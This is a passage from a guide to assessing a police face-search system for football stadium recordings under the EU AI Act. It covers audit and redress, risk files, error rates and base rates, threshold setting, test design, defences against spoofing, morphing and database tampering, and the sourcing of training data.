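On work and skills, the force should consider whether officers who used to recognise troublemakers themselves will lose that skill, which they also need in order to reject a wrong candidate. On the environment, 5,000 searches against 20,000 records amount to 100 million comparisons a season. Each takes a few hundred multiplications, so an ordinary laptop could probably do them all in under a minute. Storing the video and training the neural network use far more energy, and the force could ask its suppliers for figures.

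### Accountability: audit and redress

ALTAI's accountability questions cover auditability and risk management, including redress. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a research survey, summarises the expert group's Guidelines as requiring an external audit of every system that affects fundamental rights. ALTAI has a milder question, whether independent third parties *can* audit the system, and a police force could answer yes without ever inviting an auditor.

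There is also little agreement on how to judge the answer. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found limited research on how to evaluate auditability and risk management in AI systems, and a fragmented approach to documentation. For a face search, though, a practical test is easy to devise. An auditor picks 30 of the season's searches at random and requests, for each one:

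- the original frame and the reason for the search
- the versions of the software and the database, and the threshold
- the candidate list and the officer's decision.

The auditor then repeats the searches. If the same frame, software and database do not produce the same candidates, or if nobody can find the old version of the database, the force should not have answered yes.

This test requires the force to keep old images and database records, possibly for longer than the investigation needs them, which conflicts with the duty to delete personal data. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* reports that, under the Guidelines, a system should not go ahead in its planned form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, and people who raise concerns about it need protection. This would include an officer who reports improper searches by colleagues.

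Redress means putting things right for someone the system has harmed. Borg and colleagues decided the redress question didn't apply to their braking system because the driver remains responsible. That argument would fail for a face search, because an officer's responsibility for the decision to investigate doesn't help an innocent person who never learns that a search put them under suspicion.

A complaints form is therefore not enough, because most people affected would not know they had anything to complain about. The force needs to record which investigations began with a face search, remove a false lead from every file it has reached, and tell the person once doing so can no longer harm the investigation. If officers arrested the person or searched their home, redress should also include an apology and a way to claim compensation.

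### The Article 9 cycle

Article 9 requires the provider to set up a risk management system and maintain it for as long as the system is in use. The work goes in a cycle:

1. Identify the risks. The provider lists the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose.
2. Estimate them. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The provider has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. An officer might, for instance, photograph a protester with a phone and run the picture through the stadium system.
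3. Reduce them. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through the design, as far as this is technically feasible. For risks that it cannot eliminate, it adds controls where appropriate. It also gives deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training.
4. Test the system. This must happen before the system goes on the market or into service, against measures and thresholds that the provider fixed beforehand.
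5. Judge the remaining risk. The provider has to consider the risk left by each hazard and the overall risk, and both must be acceptable.

The provider then revisits the first two steps using experience from actual use. If officers use the system in ways nobody expected, the provider has to revise the file.

The order within the third step matters because instructions are easy to write and easy to ignore. The manual could forbid officers to run searches with pictures from their phones, but a better design accepts only frames from the stadium's recordings, so officers cannot upload other pictures.

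Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through development, design or technical information. It would cover the risk from a search function that lets officers search a whole stand of spectators, but not a general distrust of the police. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, and a football crowd includes many children.

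The Act sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk. Tokas and colleagues note that acceptability is partly a question of values, which no measurement can settle. The provider should therefore write down who judged the remaining risk acceptable and why, so that others can challenge the reasoning.

### Three answers become three risks

The team for the stadium system gave three weak answers, each of which leads to an entry in the risk file. On monitoring, it wrote that engineers check the software after every update but nobody watches the size of the database. On society and democracy, it wrote that officers can search for any face in the recordings. On redress, it wrote that the force has no procedure for people the system has wrongly matched.

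| Risk | Measure | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database grows to 40,000 people, and false leads rise from 49 to almost 100 a season | The software refuses records beyond 20,000 until the provider has repeated the accuracy tests | The provider's lead engineer | A tester tries to add record 20,001 to a full copy of the database, and the software must refuse |
| Supporters avoid lawful protest because officers can search for anyone | Officers first mark an incident, and the software accepts only faces filmed nearby within ten minutes of it | The provider's product manager | A tester attempts 100 searches outside the marked area or period, and none may run |
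| An innocent person in the database remains a suspect after a false match | A higher threshold produces fewer false leads, and one command removes a rejected lead from every file | The force's head of investigations | Staff plant 20 false leads in a training copy of the case system, and all 20 must disappear from every file within five working days |

The limit on the database is a design measure that addresses the growth in false leads. It does not reduce the 49 that already occur, so the provider still has to decide whether that number is acceptable.

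The second measure reduces the number of people officers can search for, but supporters will benefit only if they know about it and trust it. The test shows whether the restriction works, but the force needs the survey to find out whether it reduces the chilling effect. An officer could also mark an incident that never happened, so a supervisor should compare a sample of marked incidents with the video.

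The third entry shows how to estimate the remaining risk. At a threshold of 0.70, 49 searches a season wrongly return someone. If officers reject nine out of ten of these leads, they would still investigate about five innocent people a season. Raising the threshold to 0.80 reduces the false leads to about five a season, so at the same rejection rate they would investigate about one innocent person every two seasons.

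That estimate is probably too optimistic. The strangers who still score above a higher threshold are those who look most like the person in the recording, so officers will find them harder to reject. The system would also miss 25 of the 100 enrolled people instead of 10. The force might accept these extra misses for thrown flares but not for a serious assault. In that case, the file needs two thresholds and a separate judgement of the remaining risk for each.

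Article 9 makes the provider responsible for the whole risk file, even if a police officer owns one of the entries. If the police force is itself the provider, it can assign an officer to clean up case files. Otherwise the provider needs the force's written agreement, since it cannot give the officer orders.

### Four assessments of one system

A risk file built from ALTAI answers depends on the quality of those answers, and the best evidence on that quality is discouraging. Tokas and colleagues obtained four assessments of the Norwegian product recommender. The three researchers, with expertise in human–computer interaction, machine learning and data protection, each completed one, and two senior employees of the marketplace completed the fourth together. The researchers had agreed on what to assess and practised on one section of the list to align their interpretations. The scores below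 are approximate.

| Assessor | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | Privacy: moderate | Transparency and fairness: 0 |
| Researcher 2 | Most requirements: around 3 | Robustness: 1.5 |
| Researcher 3 | Societal well-being: 3.5 to 4 | Fairness: below 1 |
| The marketplace | Privacy and transparency: 4 | All others: 1 to 1.5 |

One researcher gave transparency a 0, the other two gave it about 3, and the marketplace gave it about 4. If the diagram uses the same scale as the red questions, these scores span the entire range. The marketplace's score is strange given how little its staff could say about the recommender's internals. The assessors agreed most closely on robustness, which they all scored low.

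Tokas and colleagues describe this as low inter-rater reliability, meaning that different people assessing the same thing reach different results. They offer several explanations. The researchers lacked documents on the training data, performance and security, and had to guess because the tool has no "don't know" option. Some questions were vague, and others depended on values, on which people can disagree even with all the facts. The study cannot separate these causes, and it covers only one system, which the researchers chose to assess without the vendor's internal documents. A well-documented face search system might produce closer scores, but this would need to be tested.

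ALTAI results vary so much with the person doing the assessment that the tool is hardly objective. This casts doubt on the earlier praise in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham, 2023) for ALTAI as an objective tool that turns the expert group's guidance into measurable results.

Their criticisms have held up better. ALTAI does not account for how dangerous a system is, so software that assigns aircraft seats faces the same standard as software that controls the flight. Likewise, a 3 for accountability counts the same for the stadium system as for an online shop, although a mistake at the stadium could lead to an arrest. ALTAI recommends a fundamental rights assessment first, but failing that assessment does not lower the score. Organisations also score themselves and cannot compare their results with those of similar organisations.

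Rajamäki and colleagues report that participants in their health projects found the tool reliable and easy to use. But only one person assessed each project, so the study could not show whether a second person would have reached the same result. The participants found the recommendations long, repetitive and hard to apply. The three projects received 43 recommendations on fairness alone, and the researchers eventually wrote a shorter list of their own.

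### What a completed list can prove

Tokas and colleagues still recommend ALTAI as a way to structure a discussion, because the assessments exposed gaps in their knowledge and concerns they might otherwise have missed. The marketplace, however, found the exercise "very little useful" for judging the quality of its recommender, partly because many questions seemed meant for companies that build their own AI. The researchers agree that the list works best for a clearly defined system with serious consequences and full information from its developers. The stadium system is clearly defined and has serious consequences, and a good supply contract could secure the information.

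Disagreement between assessors is useful, so members of the stadium team should score the system separately before they meet. Where the tool forces them to guess, they should record "don't know" on paper. If the engineer gives transparency a 4 and the officer gives it a 1, the engineer may be thinking of the technical manual and the officer of a screen that shows ten faces without explanation. An average of 2.5 would hide the problem, but discussing the two scores would probably lead to a new entry in the risk file.

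A dated list with names, reasons and supporting documents can prove that specific people considered the questions before the system went into use, and can show which ones they could not answer. It cannot prove that the answers were right, that the measures work or that the system complies with the Act. To judge those, an assessor needs the test results and documents themselves. The radar diagram provides no further evidence.

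A completed list can also count against the organisation that filled it in. Under Article 9, a provider has to address the risks it knows about, so a weak answer from 2026 with no matching entry in the risk file would be awkward to explain to an investigator in 2028. Radclyffe and colleagues suggest, however, that a low score offers some protection after a failure, because the organisation can say it knew about the weakness and was working on it. That may help with public opinion.

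## Measuring accuracy and resistance to attack

The entries in the risk file depend on figures, such as 49 false leads a season, that the provider has to measure on the real system. Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout its lifecycle. It sets no numerical threshold for any of the three.

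The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page adds some more specific duties:

- The provider declares the system's accuracy, and the metrics behind the figures, in the instructions for use.
- The system has to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this.
- If the system continues to learn in use, the provider has to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.
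- The system has to withstand outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance, for example by manipulating the training data or feeding it images that cause mistakes.

ALTAI's robustness questions cover much the same topics: attacks and security, general safety, accuracy, and reliability, including fallback plans and reproducible results. The team sets its own accuracy targets.

A single pass mark would make little sense because Article 15 also applies to software that grades exams or sorts job applications. Even face searches can need different limits, depending on how serious the incident is. Without a single mark, however, a provider could call almost any result appropriate. The best protection against this is Article 9's requirement that the provider set its measures and thresholds before testing. A useful target for the stadium system would be at most 0.5% false positives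 and 5% false negatives, on frames from the stadium's own cameras, against 20,000 records.

*Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, gives examples of the evidence a provider should have, such as documented error rates and limits, and reports of robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. Some legal uncertainty remains even with this evidence. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15's provisions on both subjects.

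### Right 80% of the time, or 16%

Suppose the supplier improves the matching software, and at the chosen threshold the stadium system now has a false positive identification rate of 0.5% and a false negative identification rate of 5%. The table shows the results officers would see in a normal season and in one where almost nobody they search for is in the database.

| | 100 of the 5,000 searches are for enrolled people | 5 of the 5,000 searches are for enrolled people |
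|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 95 | about 5 |
| False matches | about 25 | about 25 |
| Share of matches that are right | about 80% | about 16% |

The software, the threshold and both error rates are the same in each column. The number of false matches depends on how many searches are for people outside the database, and that number hardly changes (4,900 against 4,995). The number of correct matches depends on how many searches are for enrolled people, and that falls to a twentieth. Statisticians call the share of enrolled people among all searches the base rate. If p is the base rate, the calculation is:

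share of matches that are right = p × (1 − false negative rate) ÷ [p × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − p) × false positive rate]

This could easily happen at the stadium if, for example, the club qualified for a European competition and officers started searching for visiting supporters from abroad, few of whom would be in a local police database. An officer who had learned to expect four good leads out of five would now get about one in six. To get back to 80%, the force would need a false positive rate of about 0.024%, or one false match in 4,200 searches. Raising the threshold that far would probably make it miss some of the five people it could have found.

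A provider can therefore state the two error rates, but it cannot promise that 80% of matches will be right, because that share also depends on the base rate, which the force has to estimate from its own searches.

The effect is stronger for a camera at the gate. If 30,000 spectators arrive and ten are on a list of banned visitors, the same error rates would produce nine or ten correct alarms and about 150 false ones, so only 6% of alarms would be right. The US standards agency NIST, which runs the best-known tests of face recognition, uses a football stadium as one example of this problem. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a watchlist search that handles tens of thousands of people a day, almost none of whom are on the list, and in which a false positive can lead to action against a bystander.

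### What a larger database does

The false positive rate of 0.5% applies to a database of 20,000 people. It corresponds to about one false match in four million comparisons, by the formula from the walk-through of a face search. The table shows the effect of enrolling more people at the same threshold.

| Records in the database | False positive identification rate | False matches a season | Share of matches that are right |
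|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.5% | about 25 | 80% |
| 40,000 | 1% | about 49 | 66% |
| 200,000 | 4.9% | about 240 | 28% |

The last column shows the pessimistic case, in which nobody in the new records appears in the recordings, so the number of correct matches stays at 95. This case is realistic if the force imports records from distant cities.

NIST describes raising the threshold as the typical remedy when a database grows, and warns that the formula does not fit every product. Some algorithms adjust each score according to the other faces in the database, and others search an index instead of comparing the new face with every record. With some of these, the false positive rate stays roughly constant as the database grows, but the score for a given pair of photos may change whenever somebody adds a record, and deleting a person may be complicated. A calculation from one-to-one results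 might therefore be wrong in either direction, so a provider should test at the planned database size and at any larger size it wants to allow.

### Setting the threshold

According to NIST, system owners usually start from a false positive rate they can accept, for example to limit how many candidates human reviewers have to examine. If the stadium police can properly investigate about 25 false leads a season, their target is 25 out of 4,900, or about 0.5%.

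The provider then has to find the score that produces this rate. It could search the database with photos of 2,000 people who are not in it and record the highest score from each search. With a target of 0.5%, ten of the 2,000 searches can return a match. The provider therefore sets the threshold at the eleventh-highest recorded score, so that only ten exceed it.

The threshold will give a rate of exactly 0.5% on these 2,000 searches because the provider chose it to do so. That result doesn't show how the system will perform on other people. The provider needs photos of different people for the test, and should keep them from the engineers until the software and threshold are final. If the engineers test five versions on the same photos and keep the best, its result will overstate its accuracy, partly because of luck.

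A threshold cannot be carried over from another product, because algorithms score on different scales. Grother (2026), the head of NIST's face tests, gives an example in the talk *Face Recognition*, using two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm gave the pair a score of 0.4118 and a 2024 algorithm gave it 6803.72, and both scores were strong matches. A 2014 algorithm gave the same pair 0.562, which was too low to count as a match. Scales can also change between versions of one product, so the provider has to set the threshold again after an update.

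Suppliers often recommend a threshold based on their own trials. NIST points out that the people in those trials may differ from the people the system will search for, which can make false positives more common than expected. The same threshold can produce very different error rates for different groups of people. NIST recommends external tests before deployment and tests of the operational system, including large batches of offline searches.

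### Designing the test

ISO/IEC 19795, the international series of standards for testing biometric performance, distinguishes three kinds of test. A technology evaluation runs stored images through the software, a scenario evaluation uses volunteers in a realistic simulation, and an operational evaluation measures the installed system in use. Tests on stored images are inexpensive and repeatable, so they suit the large number of comparisons needed to measure a false positive rate. Tests with volunteers are better for finding out how the stadium's cameras affect the images of faces.

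Testers measure the two error rates with separate sets of searches. In the standard method, as NIST describes it, the tester builds a database of a fixed size and runs one set of searches for people who are in it and another for people who are not.

For the stadium, a provider could recruit 300 volunteers, photograph them as the police photograph people they enrol, and add them to a test database of 20,000. The volunteers would then attend real matches in different seats, under floodlights and in the rain, some wearing caps or scarves. Officers would choose frames from the recordings just as they would after an incident. If the software can't find a face in a frame, the search should count as a miss, because leaving such frames out would test the system only on images it can handle.

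Mistakes in the test data also distort the result. NIST (2021) corrected its mugshot results after finding images that did not belong in the test, including tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs on the wall behind the person. Removing them lowered the false negative rates of all algorithms. If one person appears in the database under two names, a correct match with the second record counts as a false positive. Grother lists such labelling errors, along with twins and siblings, among the causes of high scores between images labelled as different people. The tester should therefore inspect every apparent false positive by eye before counting it, and record any corrections.

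Identical twins limit the accuracy of face recognition. On Grother's figures, about 0.7% of people in the United States have an identical twin. At that rate, around 140 of the 20,000 people in the stadium database would have one, and the software might return the enrolled person when their twin appears in a recording. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025), a talk by an executive of the face recognition company ROC, suggests that algorithms may never solve this problem and that other information about the person works better. For the stadium, this could be as simple as checking whether the enrolled twin was at work during the match.

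### How many searches are enough?

If a system makes no errors in n independent searches, its true error rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. A test with no errors in 3,000 searches therefore supports a claim that the error rate is below 0.1%, but not that it is zero. The rule comes from the chance of seeing no errors, which is (1 − r)^n if the error rate is r. Setting that chance equal to 0.05 gives an r of almost exactly 3/n.

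The stadium system will make some errors, so its measured error rate must be well below the target to show that the true rate meets it. At a true rate of 0.5%, the expected number of false positives in 3,000 searches is 15, but a system with that rate or a slightly higher one would often produce only 13 or 14 by chance. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 0.5%, the provider can have at most eight false positives. The same limit of eight applies to misses among the 300 volunteers, since the target of 5% also gives an expected 15.

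A test with fewer people gives very little certainty. If the force looked at the 100 enrolled people in one season and found the system had missed five, the actual false negative rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 2% to about 11%.

These figures hold only if the searches are independent. Ten frames of one volunteer are not independent, because a face that is hard to recognise in one frame will probably be hard to recognise in the next. For the false positive rate, the provider would ideally search for 3,000 different people. Few providers could get 3,000 volunteers into a stadium, so it is reasonable to use stored images for most of these searches and degrade them to resemble the stadium's footage. The provider should then use the 300 volunteers to test whether the degraded images were realistic, by removing each volunteer's record and searching for them again.

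### What the NIST results show

NIST tests face recognition software on large collections of photos that developers never see. In the one-to-many tests, which correspond to a face search, the best algorithms are very accurate on mugshots. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* (February 2023) reports that Idemia matched 99.88% correctly in the mugshot test with 12 million faces. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a false negative rate of 0.15% for an algorithm from NEC.

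IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that in the latest round, from August 2026, it came first in all the mugshot tests, including the one with 12 million people. It also reported first place in a test with visa and border photos, with over 40% fewer identification errors than its 2025 entry. The announcement gives no absolute error rates, so a buyer can conclude that the product is among the best on such photos but cannot tell how many people it would miss.

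A false negative rate is informative only together with the false positive rate at the same threshold. According to Klare, NIST's table for large mugshot databases in April 2025 gave false negative rates at a false positive rate of 0.3%. NIST also publishes results without a threshold, which measure only whether the right person is at or near the top of the candidate list. These results suit investigations in which an officer always looks at the closest faces, but not the stadium system, which hides every candidate below its threshold.

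The stadium's assumed false positive rate is much higher than the mugshot results would suggest because its system works with frames of a moving crowd. Its database of 20,000 people is 600 times smaller than one with 12 million. If an algorithm followed the formula, a threshold that gave 0.3% false positives among 12 million people would give about 0.0005% among 20,000, or one false match in 200,000 searches. The assumed rate of 0.5% is a thousand times higher, which would be far too pessimistic for mugshots.

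NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes its low error rates to mostly excellent photos of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Error rates are higher on harder photos. Klare describes one test, though still with police photos of people standing still, in which software had to match frontal photos with profile photos in a database of 1.6 million. Several algorithms put the right person first about 95% of the time. Their miss rate of about 5% was some 40 times Idemia's rate on ordinary mugshots, even though the profile test used a smaller database and had no threshold that could exclude a correct candidate.

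Face recognition software is improving fastest on difficult images. Klare's comparison of older and newer algorithms found that, over three years, errors changed little on one-to-one mugshot comparisons but fell by more than two-thirds when the head was turned by more than 45 degrees. In an informal experiment in 2026, Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself among photos of 12 million other people. Ten algorithms found it from earlier and later pictures of him, including one in full profile and one in shadow. However, the experiment tested only one face, and with some other pictures the software failed or found only a weak match.

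Grother calls the conditions under which face recognition works the "capture envelope". It has limits for head angle, lighting, blur, resolution, covered parts of the face and image compression. Outside these limits, the software may match the wrong people as well as miss the right ones. In Grother's example, a face of 32 by 24 pixels received a high score against a photo of somebody else. False matches and missed matches both increased as heads turned away from the camera. A threshold set with sharp photos could therefore produce far more false matches than planned when officers search with tiny faces from the far stand. The simplest protection is a minimum face size, below which the software does not run a search. The provider can find a suitable minimum by shrinking the test images step by step until the error rates exceed their targets.

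Results from actual use on poor images are scarce and hard to compare. NIST cites the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system generated thousands of false-positive matches, according to the Federal Trade Commission. Nobody can convert that count into a rate without the number of searches. NIST ran a test on video of uncooperative people in 2024, and Klare has called for such images to become part of its regular benchmarks. Until such figures exist for stadium crowds, the provider's own test is the best evidence available. Even a perfect NIST result would not replace that test, since Grother stresses that NIST's benchmarks are not certification.

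### Attacks on a face search

Accuracy tests measure how well a system performs when nobody is trying to deceive it. An attacker can target the face presented to the camera, the image on its way to the software, or the records in the database. How much each attack matters depends on whether the system verifies a claimed identity or identifies an unknown person.

| Attack | What happens | Verification, such as a phone or passport gate | Search of stadium recordings |
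|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Somebody presents a photo, screen or mask of another person | A main threat, because a match brings access | Less likely, but could put an innocent person under suspicion |
| Evasion | Somebody covers or alters their face to avoid a match | Minor, because the person just fails to get in | The main threat |
| Injection | An attacker bypasses the camera and feeds in a false image | A main threat when people use their own phones | Requires access to the camera network or stored recordings |
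| Morphing | One enrolled photo resembles two people | Serious where applicants supply their own passport photos | Serious if the police import photos that people supplied themselves |
| Database tampering | Somebody deletes, swaps or adds records | Serious | Serious, because it can hide a suspect or incriminate someone else |

Grother notes that faces are easy to copy because photos of most people are available online or can be taken in public. For identity checks by phone, Klare considers injection, in which an attacker replaces the camera's signal, a bigger threat than deepfakes, because the attacker can use a genuine photo of the victim just as well as an artificial one. This is a vendor's judgement without figures, but the reasoning is convincing, because a check for signs of artificial images would miss a genuine photo.

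The stadium police control their own cameras, so a supporter in the stands cannot inject footage. A dishonest employee or a network intruder might, for example by replacing a few seconds of video to place somebody at the scene of a fight. The camera system can make this harder by digitally signing video as it records, and the search software can reject footage whose signature is invalid.

Morphing produces one picture that resembles two people. If one of them obtains a passport with such a picture, both can use it. In a police database, a morphed photo could lead officers who search for one person to the name of the other. A police force can largely rule this out by taking all its enrolment photos itself, but it loses this protection if it copies records from a database of applicant-submitted photos.

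Article 15 also covers poisoning, in which someone manipulates the training data or a ready-made component so that the finished model malfunctions. The stadium police cannot detect this by checking their own database. They depend on the supplier to know where its data and components came from, and to test whether an unusual pattern in an image makes the software match the wrong person.

### Testing the defences

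ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing defences against presentation attacks, in which somebody shows the camera a fake or a disguised face. It has two main error measures for the component that detects attacks:

- The attack presentation classification error rate is the share of attacks of one type that the detector accepts as genuine.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate is the share of genuine presentations that the detector mistakes for attacks.

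The tester calculates the attack error rate separately for each type of fake. Suppose a detector accepts two of 100 printed photos and 30 of 100 realistic masks. The average of 16% would understate the risk, because an attacker would choose a mask. The rate at which the detector rejects genuine users also matters, since a detector that rejected everybody would stop every attack but be unusable.

For complete systems, the standard measures how often an impostor gets past both the detector and the comparison. The concealer attack presentation non-identification rate suits the stadium. It is the share of searches in which a person trying to avoid recognition does not appear among the candidates. The provider could measure it by filming the same 300 volunteers once with their faces uncovered and once in a cap and scarf. If the system misses 5% of the uncovered faces and 40% of the covered ones,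 the provider knows how much of its accuracy depends on supporters not hiding their faces. These figures are invented, and the real difference could be much smaller or larger. Scarves are normal clothing at a winter match, so the software should report that a face is too covered to search and must not treat the scarf as a sign of guilt.

CEN/TS 18099, a European technical specification, covers the testing of defences against injection attacks. A tester feeds false images or video into the system, bypassing the camera. As with presentation attacks, the tester measures how many attacks get through and how many genuine images the system rejects.

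Grother describes two opportunities to detect morphed photos. An office that receives a photo can examine it alone. This can work well if the detector was trained on morphs made by the same tool, but it works poorly on morphs from unfamiliar tools, so a detector's results on known tools are a poor guide to its performance on new ones. A border gate can compare the stored photo with a live one, and detection then generalises better because the software can compare identities instead of looking for traces of editing. The stadium police normally have no trustworthy second photo at enrolment, so they should take the enrolment photos themselves.

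The rule of three needs more caution with attacks than with ordinary errors, because a real attacker will look for a method that the tester did not try. If 60 attacks with printed photos all fail, the success rate is below 5% with 95% confidence, but only for attacks like those in the test. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists red teaming, in which testers search for weaknesses, as a check for Article 15. To test for database tampering, a red team could delete ten records from a copy of the stadium database, swap the photos of ten others and add ten more. The system passes only if it identifies all 30 changes before the next search.

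### When the system fails

A search of old recordings is rarely urgent, so fallback plans are easier to make than for a live system. If the software stops working, the stadium police can keep the footage and wait, or show the frames to officers who know the supporters. For a serious assault they might need an answer the same evening, so the plan should list those officers and their contact details. Buscemi and colleagues recommend checking that a system has spare components and can hand control to a person, and suggest testing this by deliberately causing faults. For instance, the provider could disconnect the database during a trial search.

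A failure is dangerous when it looks like a normal result. If half the database fails to load, the software will return fewer candidates, and officers will think the people in the recordings are unknown. An empty list should therefore appear only when the software has searched all 20,000 records with a usable image. Otherwise, the screen should show an error. If the force suspects tampering, it should stop all searches, restore a verified copy of the database and repeat every search made since the last successful check.

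Buscemi and colleagues recommend reviewing whether a model's confidence scores match its performance. A face search produces similarity scores, which are not probabilities, so the equivalent check for the stadium system is whether the threshold still produces the false positive rate that the provider promised.

### Accuracy over time

A face search can become less accurate without any change to the software, because people's faces age after their photos are stored. Grother reports tests of a Clearview AI algorithm with 3.8 million searches of a database of 1.6 million people. Ten years after enrolment, it missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men who had been young teenagers in their first photo. Some other algorithms did much better, and recognition worked best for people between 30 and 60. In the stadium system, the risk is greatest for young supporters whose photos are several years old,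 so the force might need to replace those photos or delete those records sooner than others.

Other changes can be more sudden. A new camera may compress images more heavily, a software update can shift the scores, and a new away section may put many faces too far from the lens. Researchers call it drift when the data in use gradually depart from the test data. The provider should rerun the original test after every change to the software, cameras or database, and at least once a season.

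The provider can use an unchanged test set to measure the effects of a software update, but not the effects of aging faces or a different crowd, because the photos stay the same. The provider therefore also needs new recordings, for example of 50 volunteers from the original test and 50 new ones each season. These 100 people are too few to confirm the 5% target, but testing them would probably reveal a jump to 20%.

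Searching for volunteers who are definitely enrolled is one way to find out how often the software misses people. Ordinary searches are a poor substitute. Officers will discover many false matches when they investigate them, but they usually don't learn about misses, because an empty list looks the same whether the person is missing from the database or the software has failed to recognise them. If the number of empty lists rose, the force might conclude that more strangers were coming to the stadium when in fact its photos were getting old.

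The feedback loops in Article 15 can arise in a similar way. Suppose the system adds the new image to a person's record whenever an officer confirms a match. If the officer confirms the wrong person, that person's record now contains a stranger's face. The next search for the stranger will return the innocent person again, with a higher score, and the officer will take this as further evidence. It is debatable whether adding photos counts as "learning" under Article 15 when the neural network itself stays the same, but the harm would be the same. The stadium system should add only photos that the police took when they had established the person's identity by other means.

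## Training data and error rates across groups

The stadium system's false positive identification rate of 0.5% is an average over everyone the police search for. Suppose 4,000 of the 4,900 searches for people outside the database are for members of one group, for which the rate is 0.1%, and the other 900 are for members of a smaller group, for which it is 2.3%. The larger group's searches produce four false matches a season and the smaller group's about 21. The total is about 25, so the system meets its target, but the smaller group accounts for 84% of the false matches and 18% of these searches.

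A gap in error rates between groups often comes from the photos used to train the neural network to tell faces apart. Article 10 of the Act regulates those photos and requires the provider to look for such gaps.

### Article 10, step by step

Article 10 covers training data, from which the network learns, validation data, which developers use to tune it, and test data. The provider has to work through these steps:

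1. Origin. The provider establishes where the data came from and, for personal data, why somebody originally collected them. "Downloaded from a university website" is a poor answer if the university had copied the photos from somewhere else.
2. Collection. It describes how the data were gathered and the choices behind this, such as leaving out children.
3. Labelling. This step includes cleaning and updating. For faces, the essential label is identity, because the network learns from sets of pictures that supposedly show the same person.
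4. Fitness for the place and people of use. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and must reflect the setting in which the system will work. Studio portraits say little about floodlit faces under caps, filmed from above.
5. Search for bias. The provider looks for biases that are likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination.
6. Correction. It takes measures against the biases it finds, identifies gaps in the data and decides how to deal with them.

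The data must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". The Commission's 2021 proposal lacked that qualification, and no large collection of face images could have met the unqualified requirement.

A police force that buys its matching software cannot take the first three steps alone. Article 25(4), as amended in 2026, requires the supplier and the provider to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and help the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are generally exempt, so a force that builds its system on a free face recognition model may find that nobody has to tell it whose faces the model was trained on.

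ALTAI's fairness questions overlap with the later steps. The expert group asks whether the data represent the people concerned and whether testing for bias continues throughout the system's life. It also asks which definition of fairness the team uses, whether the team considered others, and whether it consulted the affected communities. Article 10 has no equivalent to these last three questions, but a provider has to choose a definition of fairness before it can interpret any test results by group.

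### Faces taken from the web

Developers need many pictures of each person, taken on different days, and these are easiest to find for celebrities. Most large public training sets therefore consist of photos that software copied from the web, with labels from search results or captions.

Many labels in face recognition training data are wrong. As of 2022, researchers put the share of wrong labels at over 50% in the original version of MS-Celeb-1M, a widely used set of celebrity photos. Automatic cleaning brought the share below 10% in WebFace42M, a set of 42 million images, but that could still leave up to 4.2 million wrong labels. In one experiment, correcting 10% of the wrong labels helped about as much as doubling the size of the set. A provider with a limited budget might do better to check the photos it has than to collect more.

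Celebrities are also a poor sample of the public. About 70% of the people in WebFace42M were white and 38% were women, and most datasets had no reliable record of age or ethnicity. A network trained on few faces from a group has little data for learning to tell that group's members apart.

Publishers have withdrawn some of these sets. Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M in 2019 after criticism that the people in it had not consented, but copies continued to circulate. Withdrawing a set also doesn't change networks already trained on it. Many public sets allow only non-commercial research, yet researchers have found evidence of commercial use. The stadium force should ask its supplier for the name, version and licence of every training set, including those used to train any ready-made network, and whether the publisher has since withdrawn it.

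### What the scraping ban covers

Article 5(1)(e) bans AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or from CCTV footage. The ban covers selling such a system, putting it into service for this purpose and using it. Scraping is untargeted if the software gathers whatever faces it finds, rather than, for example, pictures of one particular missing person.

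Because of the mention of CCTV, the stadium police may not let software collect every face from a match recording and add it to the reference database in case it becomes useful.

A training set normally falls outside the ban because nobody searches it to find out who a person is. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices exclude face collections used to train or test models if the people in them are not identified. This leaves some doubt about sets that name people, such as MS-Celeb-1M. If a developer keeps such a set in a form that can be searched for an unknown face, the set begins to look like a facial recognition database.

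Scraping that falls outside the ban can still be unlawful. Data protection law applies to the photos, and the provider has to explain their origin under Article 10.

### Recording ethnicity to find bias

To calculate error rates by group, the provider has to know who belongs to which group. Age and sex are ordinary personal data, but ethnicity is one of the special categories that EU law protects more strictly. The 2026 amendment moved the rule on using special-category data to detect and correct bias from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a.

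Under the European Union's text, a provider of a high-risk system may exceptionally process special categories of data as far as this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Data protection law continues to apply, and the provider must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
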